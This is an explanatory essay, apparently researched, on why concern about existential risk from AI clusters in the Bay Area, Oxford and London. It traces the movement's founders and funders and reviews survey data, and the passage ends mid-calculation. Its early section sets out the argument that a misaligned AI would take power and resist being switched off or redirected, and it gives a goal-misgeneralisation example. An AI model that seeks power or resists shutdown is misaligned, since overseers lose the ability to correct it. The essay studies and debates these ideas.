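# Why belief in existential risk from AI is concentrated in Silicon Valley, Oxford and London, and how far culture explains it

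## The observation and the explanations offered for it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry back to the early days of computing, in the work of Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The organised movement around it is much younger and developed mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford and London. Very little of a similar movement emerged in Japan, despite the country's many robots and long record in AI research.

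The independent scholar Bill Benzon took up that contrast in May 2022. On Astral Codex Ten, a blog with a large following among people who worry about AI, he asked whether anyone knew how the Japanese felt about rogue AI as a threat to human existence. His post *Who's losing sleep at the prospect of AIs going rogue?* (2022) records the question and the best answer he got. He had reasons to expect little worry. Frederik Schodt's 1988 book on Japanese robotics describes Shinto ceremonies to welcome new industrial robots to the assembly line, and in the *Astro Boy* comics some robots run amok but none comes close to threatening everyone. Benzon wrote that attitudes to robots were close to attitudes to rogue AI but not the same, and he set aside the fear of losing jobs, which he took to exist everywhere.

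A reader with the pen name Erusian answered that they had never met "AI catastrophism" among engineers abroad, and placed it in a few subcultures, mostly around northern California. Erusian said computer scientists elsewhere did write about AI risk, but about problems such as broken encryption. This account overlooks Oxford and London, and Erusian described the whole reply as speculation and half-remembered television. The observation therefore began as two people's impression. It may still be right, but testing it requires some care in defining terms.

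### The terms and the core argument

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or a drastic, permanent loss of its potential. The second outcome would include futures in which people survive, such as one where machines run the world and keep people as pets.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Bengio and colleagues still called it hypothetical in February 2026. In *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary reports that by September executives at OpenAI and Nvidia were announcing an "AGI era", and that people in the field dispute what the term means. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Asia Times reports that leading companies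 openly aim to build it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system has aims that conflict with theirs.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figures people give are hard to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, at 10 to 20% for extinction, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 25% for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios also points out that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as they would a safety warning about an aeroplane.

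The argument behind these numbers is that AI will probably reach human level across the board and then pass it quickly, as it did in Go. According to *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The argument also holds that developers cannot fully control which goals a system picks up in training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. On this argument, a misaligned system has a reason to take power from people even if it is not conscious and does not hate them, because almost any goal is easier to reach if people cannot switch the system off or redirect it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that such a system will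 take power if it is capable of doing so.

Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, and she likens claims that are not to religious arguments. Others accept the logic but doubt the forecasts, which seems to be the more common disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview show, into separate premises. On existential risk they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones, and the two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist,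 both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions explained much more of the disagreement about AI companionship than about existential risk.

If the two camps do not differ in their values, then a cultural influence such as a story or a religion would have to make people calm about AI by changing what they expect machines to do. However, this evidence comes from guests on one American podcast, who may share values that people in Osaka or Lagos do not.

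### What "belief clusters here" can mean

People who say that belief in AI risk is a Silicon Valley thing may mean that its organisations are there. Institutes, grant-makers, forums and shared offices have addresses, so an observer can count them. The Guardian's *The office block where AI ‘doomers’ gather to predict the apocalypse* describes a tower in central Berkeley where researchers test frontier models and forecast disasters. A movement's organisations can be concentrated in a few cities even if most people there have never heard of it.

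The claim may instead concern AI researchers, wherever they work. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3% of the answers named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 7% for jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control, which some readers would add to the 3%. The survey is good evidence that existential risk does not preoccupy the field, but weaker evidence about belief, since a researcher who thinks extinction has a one-in-twenty chance may still worry more about fraud or propaganda.

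The claim may instead be about the general public, and that version could be false even if the other two are true, or the reverse. Axios notes that Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before most of them had heard of p(doom). Public exposure to the idea of existential risk grew in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 100 million views within days, so surveys from before and after that month may not be comparable.

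Fear of robots, unease about AI products and belief in extinction risk are confused throughout this debate, but a person can hold any one without the others. One respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues said they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 and were most troubled by what armies and profit-hungry companies do with much stupider systems. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, the people the press calls doomers mostly do not expect the *Terminator* films to come true. They worry about software that copies and improves itself, or about a person who uses AI to design a virus. A Japanese family's fondness for a robot dog is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to the argument from misalignment if they heard it.

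### Five explanations

Five explanations have been proposed, and several could be true together. They fit different versions of the claim. For example, a network of friends can explain where the institutes are, but it does little to explain how members of the public in Japan feel about chatbots.

**Founders and networks.** On this view, a small number of people took up the idea early and recruited others, and the movement is concentrated where they happened to live. Effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with money and careers, began at Oxford, and Tech Policy Press reports that many people in AI safety came in through it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarising earlier fieldwork, mentions close-knit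 networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on reputation. If this is the main cause, large organised groups with no personal or financial tie to the founding circles should be very rare. Finding several that arose independently in other countries would be strong evidence against it. The early warnings by Turing and Wiener are not, because no movement grew out of them.

Selection may also produce the cluster, if people who already worry about AI move to where others share their concern. It is easily confused with the network explanation because both put worried people in the same building, but under selection they were worried before they arrived. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the declared aim of avoiding an AI catastrophe, and Hindustan Times notes that they attracted many employees who shared it. A 22-year-old who reads about AI risk in Warsaw and takes a job in San Francisco adds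 to the cluster there without San Francisco having persuaded her of anything. Researchers could test for selection by asking people what they believed before they moved or, better, by surveying them on arrival and again some years later. If newcomers arrived indifferent and became believers, that would show that the place or the work had changed their minds, which selection cannot explain.

People who build the most capable AI systems may worry more because they see more of what those systems can do. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that those closest to the technology tend to grow more concerned as they gain seniority, Tom's Guide reports in *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Ghaffary adds that more than 1,000 staff across the major AI companies signed a petition in late July calling for a way to slow development. But Marks was describing a company that recruits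 worried people, and those who stay long enough to become senior may not be typical of those who joined. Comparing people within other countries would be a cleaner test. If nearness explains the worry, engineers at the leading Chinese laboratories should be more worried than Chinese academics without access to the strongest models, whatever their ties to Berkeley. If they are not, the explanation is much weaker.

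O'Donovan and colleagues cite a finding from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. This conflicts less than it appears to with the concentration of belief in existential risk among people close to AI, because an engineer who is very unsure what a system will do next may for that reason refuse to put the chance of disaster near zero. The finding does undercut the idea that insiders should converge on one confident forecast.

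**Money and careers.** Critics have long suspected that there is money in raising the alarm about AI. Ghaffary reports that many people dismiss the warnings as marketing, or as a bid for regulation that would favour the leading firms. When Hubinger spoke up, Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

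Yet a good deal of money pushes in the opposite direction. The same newspaper describes political action committees, backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump, that attack "doomers". Safety researchers in Berkeley told The Guardian that excessive pay had led some people to ignore the danger. The writer Jasmine Sun told the careers group 80,000 Hours that many people in the AI world believe anyone without shares in a frontier company will have no economic leverage. That belief gives them a reason to join a laboratory and keep building. If money explained the cluster, worry would be strongest among those who gain by voicing it and would fade among those who lose by it. Coxon left the industry altogether and kept warning, which fits that pattern badly, though one resignation is weak evidence.

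One explanation is that cultures tell different stories about machines. Benzon's question suggests this explanation, and Joi Ito, whom Benzon quotes, had already offered it in an essay on religion and slavery. In Erusian's historical version, Western writers imagined artificial people before engineers built any, and fears of being replaced at work mixed with Social Darwinism to produce the story of a superior machine race that exterminates or colonises its makers. In East Asia, real machines arrived first, in European hands. The Europeans were the threat, and capturing their machines was the way to survive. Erusian finds the same plot in the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*.

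Almost any attitude can be matched to some story after the fact, so testing such accounts requires a prediction that could fail. If Shinto and Buddhist traditions explain Japanese calm, for example, then secular or Christian countries without those traditions should be less calm. Western robot stories are also too widespread to explain by themselves why organised worry is concentrated in two or three cities, since people from Lisbon to Nebraska grew up with them.

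A narrower kind of culture might explain the concentration. *Whose Safety?* (2026) discusses Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that the movement descends from a bundle of ideologies, among them transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, with roots in the eugenics tradition. Those ideas belong to small circles in particular places, but they spread through the same friendships, forums and grants that the network explanation relies on, so the two explanations are hard to separate. One way to try is to find people who read the same books far from the network and see how many come to believe in existential risk from AI.

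## How the concern took root in the Bay Area, Oxford and London

Of the five explanations, the role of founders and their networks is the easiest to check against documents, because institutes have founding dates, tax filings and donor lists. If a few acquaintances built the movement, the same names should recur in early records on both sides of the Atlantic, and they do. But the movement's origins were more scattered than talk of a Silicon Valley belief implies. The first institute opened in Atlanta, and the Oxford institute was founded by a Swede who had found like-minded people on an internet mailing list.

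### Good's paper and the mailing lists

Oxford's oldest connection with the idea is Irving John Good, a mathematician who had broken codes alongside Turing at Bletchley Park. He held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the nearby Atlas Computer Laboratory when he published his paper on machines cleverer than people, though this connection probably explains nothing about what happened in Oxford later. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

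That proviso briefly states the alignment problem, but *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) is hardly a warning, since it opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper is not especially English either. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes a footnote in which Good traces it to a talk in Los Angeles in October 1962 and another to American electrical engineers three months later. No group formed around the paper in Oxford or anywhere else.

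The Extropians were a community of transhumanists who met online in the 1990s. Transhumanists want to use technology to lengthen life and improve human bodies and minds. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter from a book about people who work on catastrophic risks, the Extropians included Nick Bostrom, then a student of philosophy and physics, and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist. Other members included Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for promoting nanotechnology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who had quit high school to teach himself and who often corresponded with Bostrom. Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler later worked in the same Oxford office.

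In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) sets out the steps to the "Singularity", by which he meant the creation of an intelligence smarter than any human. Under the plan, a "seed AI" would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. He sent the plan to the Extropians mailing list and two others on New Year's Day.

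### From Atlanta to California

Yudkowsky had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians' list. In July 2000 they and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta, with the Atkinses' money. According to its tax filings, its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Yudkowsky went further when he announced its charitable status in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, declaring that its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly. He wrote the announcement as a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that Drexler had co-founded in the Bay Area, so he had Californian connections well before his own institute was based in California.

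The turn from enthusiasm to alarm came in the next few years. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology compiled from archived pages, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. This fits poorly with the view that people worry because they see what powerful systems can do. Yudkowsky worked outside universities and companies, and no AI system of the time was powerful enough to frighten anyone, so he seems to have reached the belief by argument.

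The institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005. Timelines describes this as a strategic move to be near technology companies and researchers, though that reads more like its own interpretation than a reason anyone gave at the time. Between December 2005 and February 2006, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 in donations to the institute. In May 2006 Thiel, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil launched the Singularity Summit at Stanford, a conference that ran every year until 2012, sometimes in New York. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* puts the foundation's total giving to the institute at more than $1.6 million.

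Thiel's case suggests that a donor's money can establish a belief in a place even if the donor doesn't hold it. According to the same profile, he thinks a technological singularity is desirable as well as important. He appears to have stopped donating to the field in 2015, and he later turned against the people he had funded. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports a lecture in which he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

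The Singularity Institute, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, recruited most effectively through a website. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and others started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote at great length about how to reason well. LessWrong grew out of those posts and was created by the institute, according to the Alignment Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*. Accounts differ over who deserves credit for Overcoming Bias. One chronology names Hanson, another names Yudkowsky, and *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) counts it among the Oxford institute's own outreach projects. Hanson was a research associate at the Oxford institute, so LessWrong, the forum at the centre of the Berkeley rationalists, partly originated in Oxford.

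Anyone who read English could find these sites. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, became one of the movement's largest donors and sent money to California. In a testimonial published by MIRI, he explained that he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, and had concluded it was "worth following them across 10 time zones".

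### A benefactor in Oxford

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Oxford and had already published on existential risk. That year he introduced the example of an AI that turns the earth into paperclips because someone asked it to make more of them. He lacked money, but Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and futurist, was planning to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Martin had already featured Bostrom in a documentary.

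Ough retells the Future of Humanity Institute's own legend, in which Oxford seated Bostrom and Martin together at dinner and Bostrom won Martin over by talking about existential risk. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and he can no longer remember which dinner was which. The gift is well documented. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. A small part of it paid for a few people for three years, and Bostrom named the group the Future of Humanity Institute.

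Sandberg, one of the first people he hired, finds it surprising that the institute started. Academic funders like a topic with prestige, a track record and a place in an existing discipline, and this one had none of these. The institute depended heavily on Martin, whose school provided, by Sandberg's figures, £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million over the following two years. According to Sandberg, the Martin School provided 60% of the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016, the reinsurance company Amlin 20% and private donors 20%.

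A common criticism, which Grba (2025) makes in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is that the field won ample support from technology entrepreneurs because its mixture of transhumanism, utilitarian ethics and concern for the far future matched the worldview of Silicon Valley. That seems a fair account of who paid in California, and of who paid in Oxford after about 2015. It does not fit Oxford's first decade, when by Sandberg's figures at most about a fifth of the money could have come from Silicon Valley. A looser version of Grba's claim might still hold, since Martin was also a technology entrepreneur, though of an older generation. But the affinity would then be with rich futurists in general, and because they live in many places, it would do less to explain why the concern took root where it did.

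At first the institute worked mainly on subjects other than AI. Its first large project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of human enhancement. Besides Bostrom, the institute had three salaried researchers, who wrote papers on less relevant topics to bring in money. Existential risk received more attention in 2008, when Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky, and the institute held a conference at which Yudkowsky spoke. Ough treats Bostrom and Yudkowsky's collaboration as the moment when ideas from outside the universities entered a university.

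The two histories differ in emphasis on why the institute then turned to AI, which bears on whether the concern arose from being close to the evidence. Ough connects the change with the early 2010s, when machine learning was coming out of a long slump. Sandberg dates it from 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and found that the chapter on AI kept growing. By January 2011 a draft of a book on AI was circulating at a conference in Oxford. The results that convinced most researchers of the power of neural networks came in 2012. Sandberg's dates therefore suggest that the argument came first and technical progress then made other people willing to listen, although he is recalling events as an insider and the difference is only a year or two.

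The book appeared in 2014 as *Superintelligence* and became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up funder Y Combinator in Silicon Valley, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In 2015 researchers at the institute received $1.8 million from the first grants of the Future of Life Institute, which Musk's money made possible, and the European Research Council added €2 million. At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff.

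### Effective altruism and Cambridge

Effective altruism began in the same small circle with a different purpose. Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's first researchers, had worked out which charities did the most good per pound and had pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 an acquaintance introduced him to Will Crouch, a graduate student who later took the name MacAskill. They set up Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10% of their income to effective charities, and in 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours to advise people on careers.

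The charities that Ord favoured treated neglected diseases in poor countries, but many effective altruists later came to put humanity's long-term future first. The histories do not show how much of that shift came from Ord's colleagues and how much from the reasoning itself, which multiplies even a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future lives. Sharing staff with an institute that studied extinction risks must have encouraged the shift. If many students joined to fight malaria and only later took up AI safety, that would be evidence against selection as the whole explanation.

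Cambridge came next, and again a personal meeting seems to have mattered. Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans* (2011) is a physicist's report from a conference there that August, where Tallinn told the audience that AIs superior to humans would wipe humans out and that he wished more people would think about it. The physicist wished for something intelligent to tell him but admitted to knowing little about the topic. Price and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees in 2012. Its first executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, until then Bostrom's administrator.

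From 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames a clash between an improvising group and a slow bureaucracy, and recalls a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The faculty would presumably give a different account. Even so, it is hard to credit Oxford's academic culture with the ideas' success there. They flourished in an institute that a donor had funded, and the people who left went on to found or staff other groups, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, which broke away in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules.

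### DeepMind and the choice of London

The concern took root in London largely because of one company and, later, the British government. Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, was working as a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that machines had an even chance of reaching human level by 2028. TIME reports that this led him to begin a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2003. His thesis on "machine super intelligence" won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. In 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

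Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, when both were researchers there. The next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, to build AGI. They went to the Singularity Summit to raise money. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel, who invested. Yudkowsky, who did the most to spread the fear of superintelligence, thus helped one of the first companies trying to build it find its first backer. Tallinn's fund invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. In January 2011 Hassabis spoke at the Oxford conference where Bostrom's draft was circulating.

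Mallaby, who is English, presents the decision by DeepMind's founders to stay in London as daring. The reviewer finds this amusing, since London is a financial capital of ten million people. The founders already lived and worked there, which probably explains the decision. A second review of Mallaby's biography, posted on LessWrong as *Book review*, adds that Thiel liked the investment in 2010 partly because it was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he found the company too expensive and too mainstream to invest more in. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and kept it in London.

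The concern took hold within DeepMind through both selection and persuasion. Legg used to tell job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what dangers it could bring, and watched how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He considered being comfortable with it an important quality, so the firm favoured people who were already open to the idea. But Legg also persuaded Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, who told TIME that her conversations with him led her to worry about her children's future.

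### Larger money, OpenAI and Anthropic

Until the mid-2010s this work ran on modest sums. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, changed the scale of funding. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It came to the subject as an outsider. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute and did not recommend giving to it. Later, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a short survey of a topic GiveWell said it had not examined before, found it plausible that machines would perform many or even all cognitive tasks this century.

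According to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI a focus area in 2016. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, which Karnofsky had criticised. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI had passed $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In Oxford it gave Bostrom's institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, although the hiring freeze left much of the second grant unspent. Karnofsky's change of mind is evidence that the argument could win over a careful critic. Open Philanthropy also arrived after the network existed, and by funding the organisations it found, it made the existing centres bigger and gave newcomers a reason to go there.

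OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 with backing from Altman and Musk, who both admired *Superintelligence*. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, another early backer, had previously attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. In late 2020 and early 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, also in San Francisco. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, Ough notes, and then helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made modern chatbots usable.

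In 2022 the team behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by the prominent effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, led a very large investment in Anthropic and set up a fund that paid for AI safety work. FTX and the fund collapsed that November, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The movement carried on despite losing a major donor within days. In 2006 the loss of Thiel or Martin might have ended one of its two institutes, so whatever part luck played at the beginning, it played a much smaller one by 2022.

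### Bletchley and the British state

In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration. The government had already set up a taskforce on the most capable models, which became the AI Safety Institute and, in 2025, the AI Security Institute.

Sandberg lists eight Oxford colleagues who presented to Parliament and a 2021 report on national resilience that several of them helped to write. A prime minister quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* in a speech to the United Nations. This shows that the institute's people had access to ministers and officials, but not that they caused the summit. Other possible causes include the release of ChatGPT a year earlier, an open letter calling for a pause in AI development that made headlines around the world, and DeepMind's presence in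 London. But British officials who wanted advice on extreme risks from AI in 2023, unlike those in most other capitals, could find people an hour away who had studied the subject for a decade.

### How much turned on a dozen people

The history of AI risk looks path-dependent, meaning that early accidents fixed the outcome and later events reinforced it. Without Savulescu's tip about Martin's money, Bostrom might well have written his papers in some other city. If Legg had taken a research post in Zurich, DeepMind might not exist. Almost none of these organizations would have started where and when they did without Yudkowsky, the Atkinses, Thiel, Bostrom, Martin, Tallinn, Legg, Hassabis, Ord, MacAskill, Karnofsky and Musk.

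The idea depended much less on particular people than the organisations did. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, discussed the risks of artificial general intelligence at some length in a 2004 book. Timelines quotes a 2013 MIRI blog post that judged his analysis independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky and largely consistent with theirs. Good had made much of the argument in the 1960s, and Legg came to his forecast through a popular book. Several people evidently reached the idea on their own, but organisations appeared only where someone who held it met someone with money. This fits the network explanation well. It also means that without Yudkowsky, a similar movement would probably have formed eventually, but in different places.

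A stricter test is to look at places where people introduced the same concern and it did not take hold. In July 2005 the Singularity Institute sponsored a transhumanist conference in Caracas, but no centre followed in Venezuela. Legg spent years in Lugano. Tallinn's talk in Copenhagen led to an institute in Cambridge but none in Denmark. The Singularity Institute itself spent more than four years in Atlanta looking for staff and supporters, and found Thiel ten months after it moved west. This suggests that location mattered, since the Bay Area has an unusual number of rich people who enjoy strange ideas about technology. But the institute had also hired its first executive director, Tyler Emerson, in 2004, and a competent fundraiser might have found a patron while it was still in Atlanta.

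Language may have mattered as much as place. Bostrom and Sandberg grew up in Sweden, Tallinn in Estonia and Legg in New Zealand, and each of them reached the ideas through English, in books or on mailing lists, before moving to Britain or sending money to California. If so, a country whose engineers argue mostly in their own language would have produced fewer recruits whatever its religion or films. Japan is such a country, but its culture could also explain why it produced few recruits, and the founding history is not enough to separate the two explanations. India and Singapore would be better tests, because both have many engineers who read English and both have their own stories about artificial beings.

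The early history also explains little about people who changed their minds later. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal had both dismissed Legg's forecast, but TIME reports that both abruptly changed their minds in 2023, after the new language models appeared. Neither man lived in one of the three centres or needed their money. Evidence is a much more plausible cause of their conversion than of Yudkowsky's, which suggests that the cause of the belief may have changed as the machines improved.

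The record is also biased toward groups that succeeded, and more reading can't correct this. Sandberg warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased, and the chronologies draw heavily on the movement's own websites. Successful institutes publish final reports and attract biographers. If a few dozen people in Osaka or São Paulo argued about superintelligence on a mailing list in 1999, found no funder and stopped talking, none of these histories would mention them, and readers couldn't tell that omission from a lack of interest.

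## Who belongs to these communities now: counts and fieldwork

Surveys include people the histories leave out, such as members who never joined an institute. They show that most effective altruists live outside the main centres, and that slightly more live in London than in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Effective altruists and LessWrong readers

The largest regular count is the Effective Altruism Survey, which members of the movement fill in voluntarily. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that roughly 1,850 people answered the survey's 2024 questions on priorities. Of all respondents that year, 34.4% lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% in the rest of Europe. London had 6.7%, the Bay Area 5.7%, Washington 3.8% and New York 3.3%. The Bay Area's share was larger in earlier years. Few or no answers came from Africa, the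 Middle East and South East Asia.

In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves in the top category of engagement, compared with about half in London and Washington and a quarter across the United States. So the movement's most engaged members are more geographically concentrated than its members as a whole.

Many effective altruists care most about global health, so their number is only a rough guide to how many people worry about AI. Respondents in every region ranked both global health and AI risk near the top, but those in Britain and the rest of Europe gave AI risk a higher priority than Americans did. This would be surprising if the worry were a Californian belief, but the difference is small. On a scale that sets long-term risks against present-day poverty and illness, British respondents leaned about 0.18 points further towards long-term risks than Americans, while answers within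 each country varied by about a full point. People in the Bay Area may also be more worried than the American average.

LessWrong's readers are more American. In the forum's unofficial 2024 survey, 49% of respondents lived in the United States, 7% in Britain and 6% in Germany. Three respondents lived in India and fewer than three in Japan. This is weak evidence about Japan, because the survey was in English and only 279 people took it. The survey had 558 respondents the year before and more than 3,000 in 2016. The organiser attributed the latest fall partly to less publicity. Changes in these totals probably reflect publicity at least as much as the size of the community.

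The respondents were 92% male by sex at birth, and more than half worked or studied in computing. Even on the movement's home forum, only 24% counted themselves as members of the AI alignment community, which works on the problem. Another 29% said "sorta", and nearly half did not consider themselves members.

### Organisations and grants

Staff numbers measure these communities more directly, but they depend on who counts as working on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Technical research doubled to 600, while policy and other non-technical work grew from 100 to 500. At least 700 of those jobs were therefore new within three years. Most people in the field can't be old friends of its founders, so if networks explain why they are there, it must be through organised recruitment.

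A broader definition would give a much larger number. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms from AI. On that view, the count would include researchers who make ordinary systems more reliable, whether or not they had thought about extinction. This kind of work is growing quickly. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers accepted each year at several AI conferences rose more than a hundredfold, and their share of all accepted papers rose more than 25-fold. Many of these papers' authors may have no connection with effective altruism or LessWrong.

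Directories are useful for finding organisations but less useful for measuring where people work. *Map of AI Safety v2* introduces a popular directory on AISafety.com that sorts organisations and projects into 16 categories. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes work on a more ambitious list, still to come, for MATS, a programme that trains researchers in Berkeley. That work included several weeks in spring 2026 spent trying to find every organisation in the field, with its headcount and annual spending. Even a complete list of headquarters would leave some doubt about where people work, since an organisation with an office in Berkeley may employ people in several countries.

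Grants are even harder to assign to a city. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a fund that gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, and these recipients can be based almost anywhere. Large grants are easier to locate but can mislead, because the recipient may be unable to spend the money, as happened at Bostrom's institute. A useful total by city would have to trace grants to the people they paid. Manifund, a funding platform that publishes everything it does, would be a good place to start.

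### Adjusting for where AI researchers work

A city with many AI researchers will have many worried ones even if they worry no more than researchers elsewhere. A location quotient corrects for this by dividing the city's share of all risk-focused people by its share of all AI researchers. A quotient of 1 means the city has as many risk-focused people as its number of AI researchers would predict, and a quotient of 3 means it has three times as many.

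Suppose effective altruists stand in for risk-focused people. In the survey, 5.7% of them are in the Bay Area and 6.7% are in London. Comparable figures for AI researchers are hard to find, so suppose, for illustration, that 12% of the world's AI researchers work in the Bay Area and 2% in London. Dividing each place's share of effective altruists by its share of AI researchers gives a quotient of about 0.5 for the Bay Area (5.7 ÷ 12) and about 3.4 for London (6.7 ÷ 2). With these invented shares, effective altruists would be scarce in the Bay Area relative to AI researchers.

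The Bay Area's quotient exceeds 1 only if fewer than 5.7% of AI researchers work there, which seems unlikely because OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google are based there. But a better measure of risk-focused people could easily reverse the result. If the Bay Area had 40% of full-time AI safety staff and 12% of AI researchers, both invented figures, its quotient would be 40 ÷ 12, or about 3.3. Whether the worry is concentrated there may therefore depend on which group is counted.

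Countries allow a calculation with real figures, if population replaces the number of AI researchers. The population shares below are approximate.

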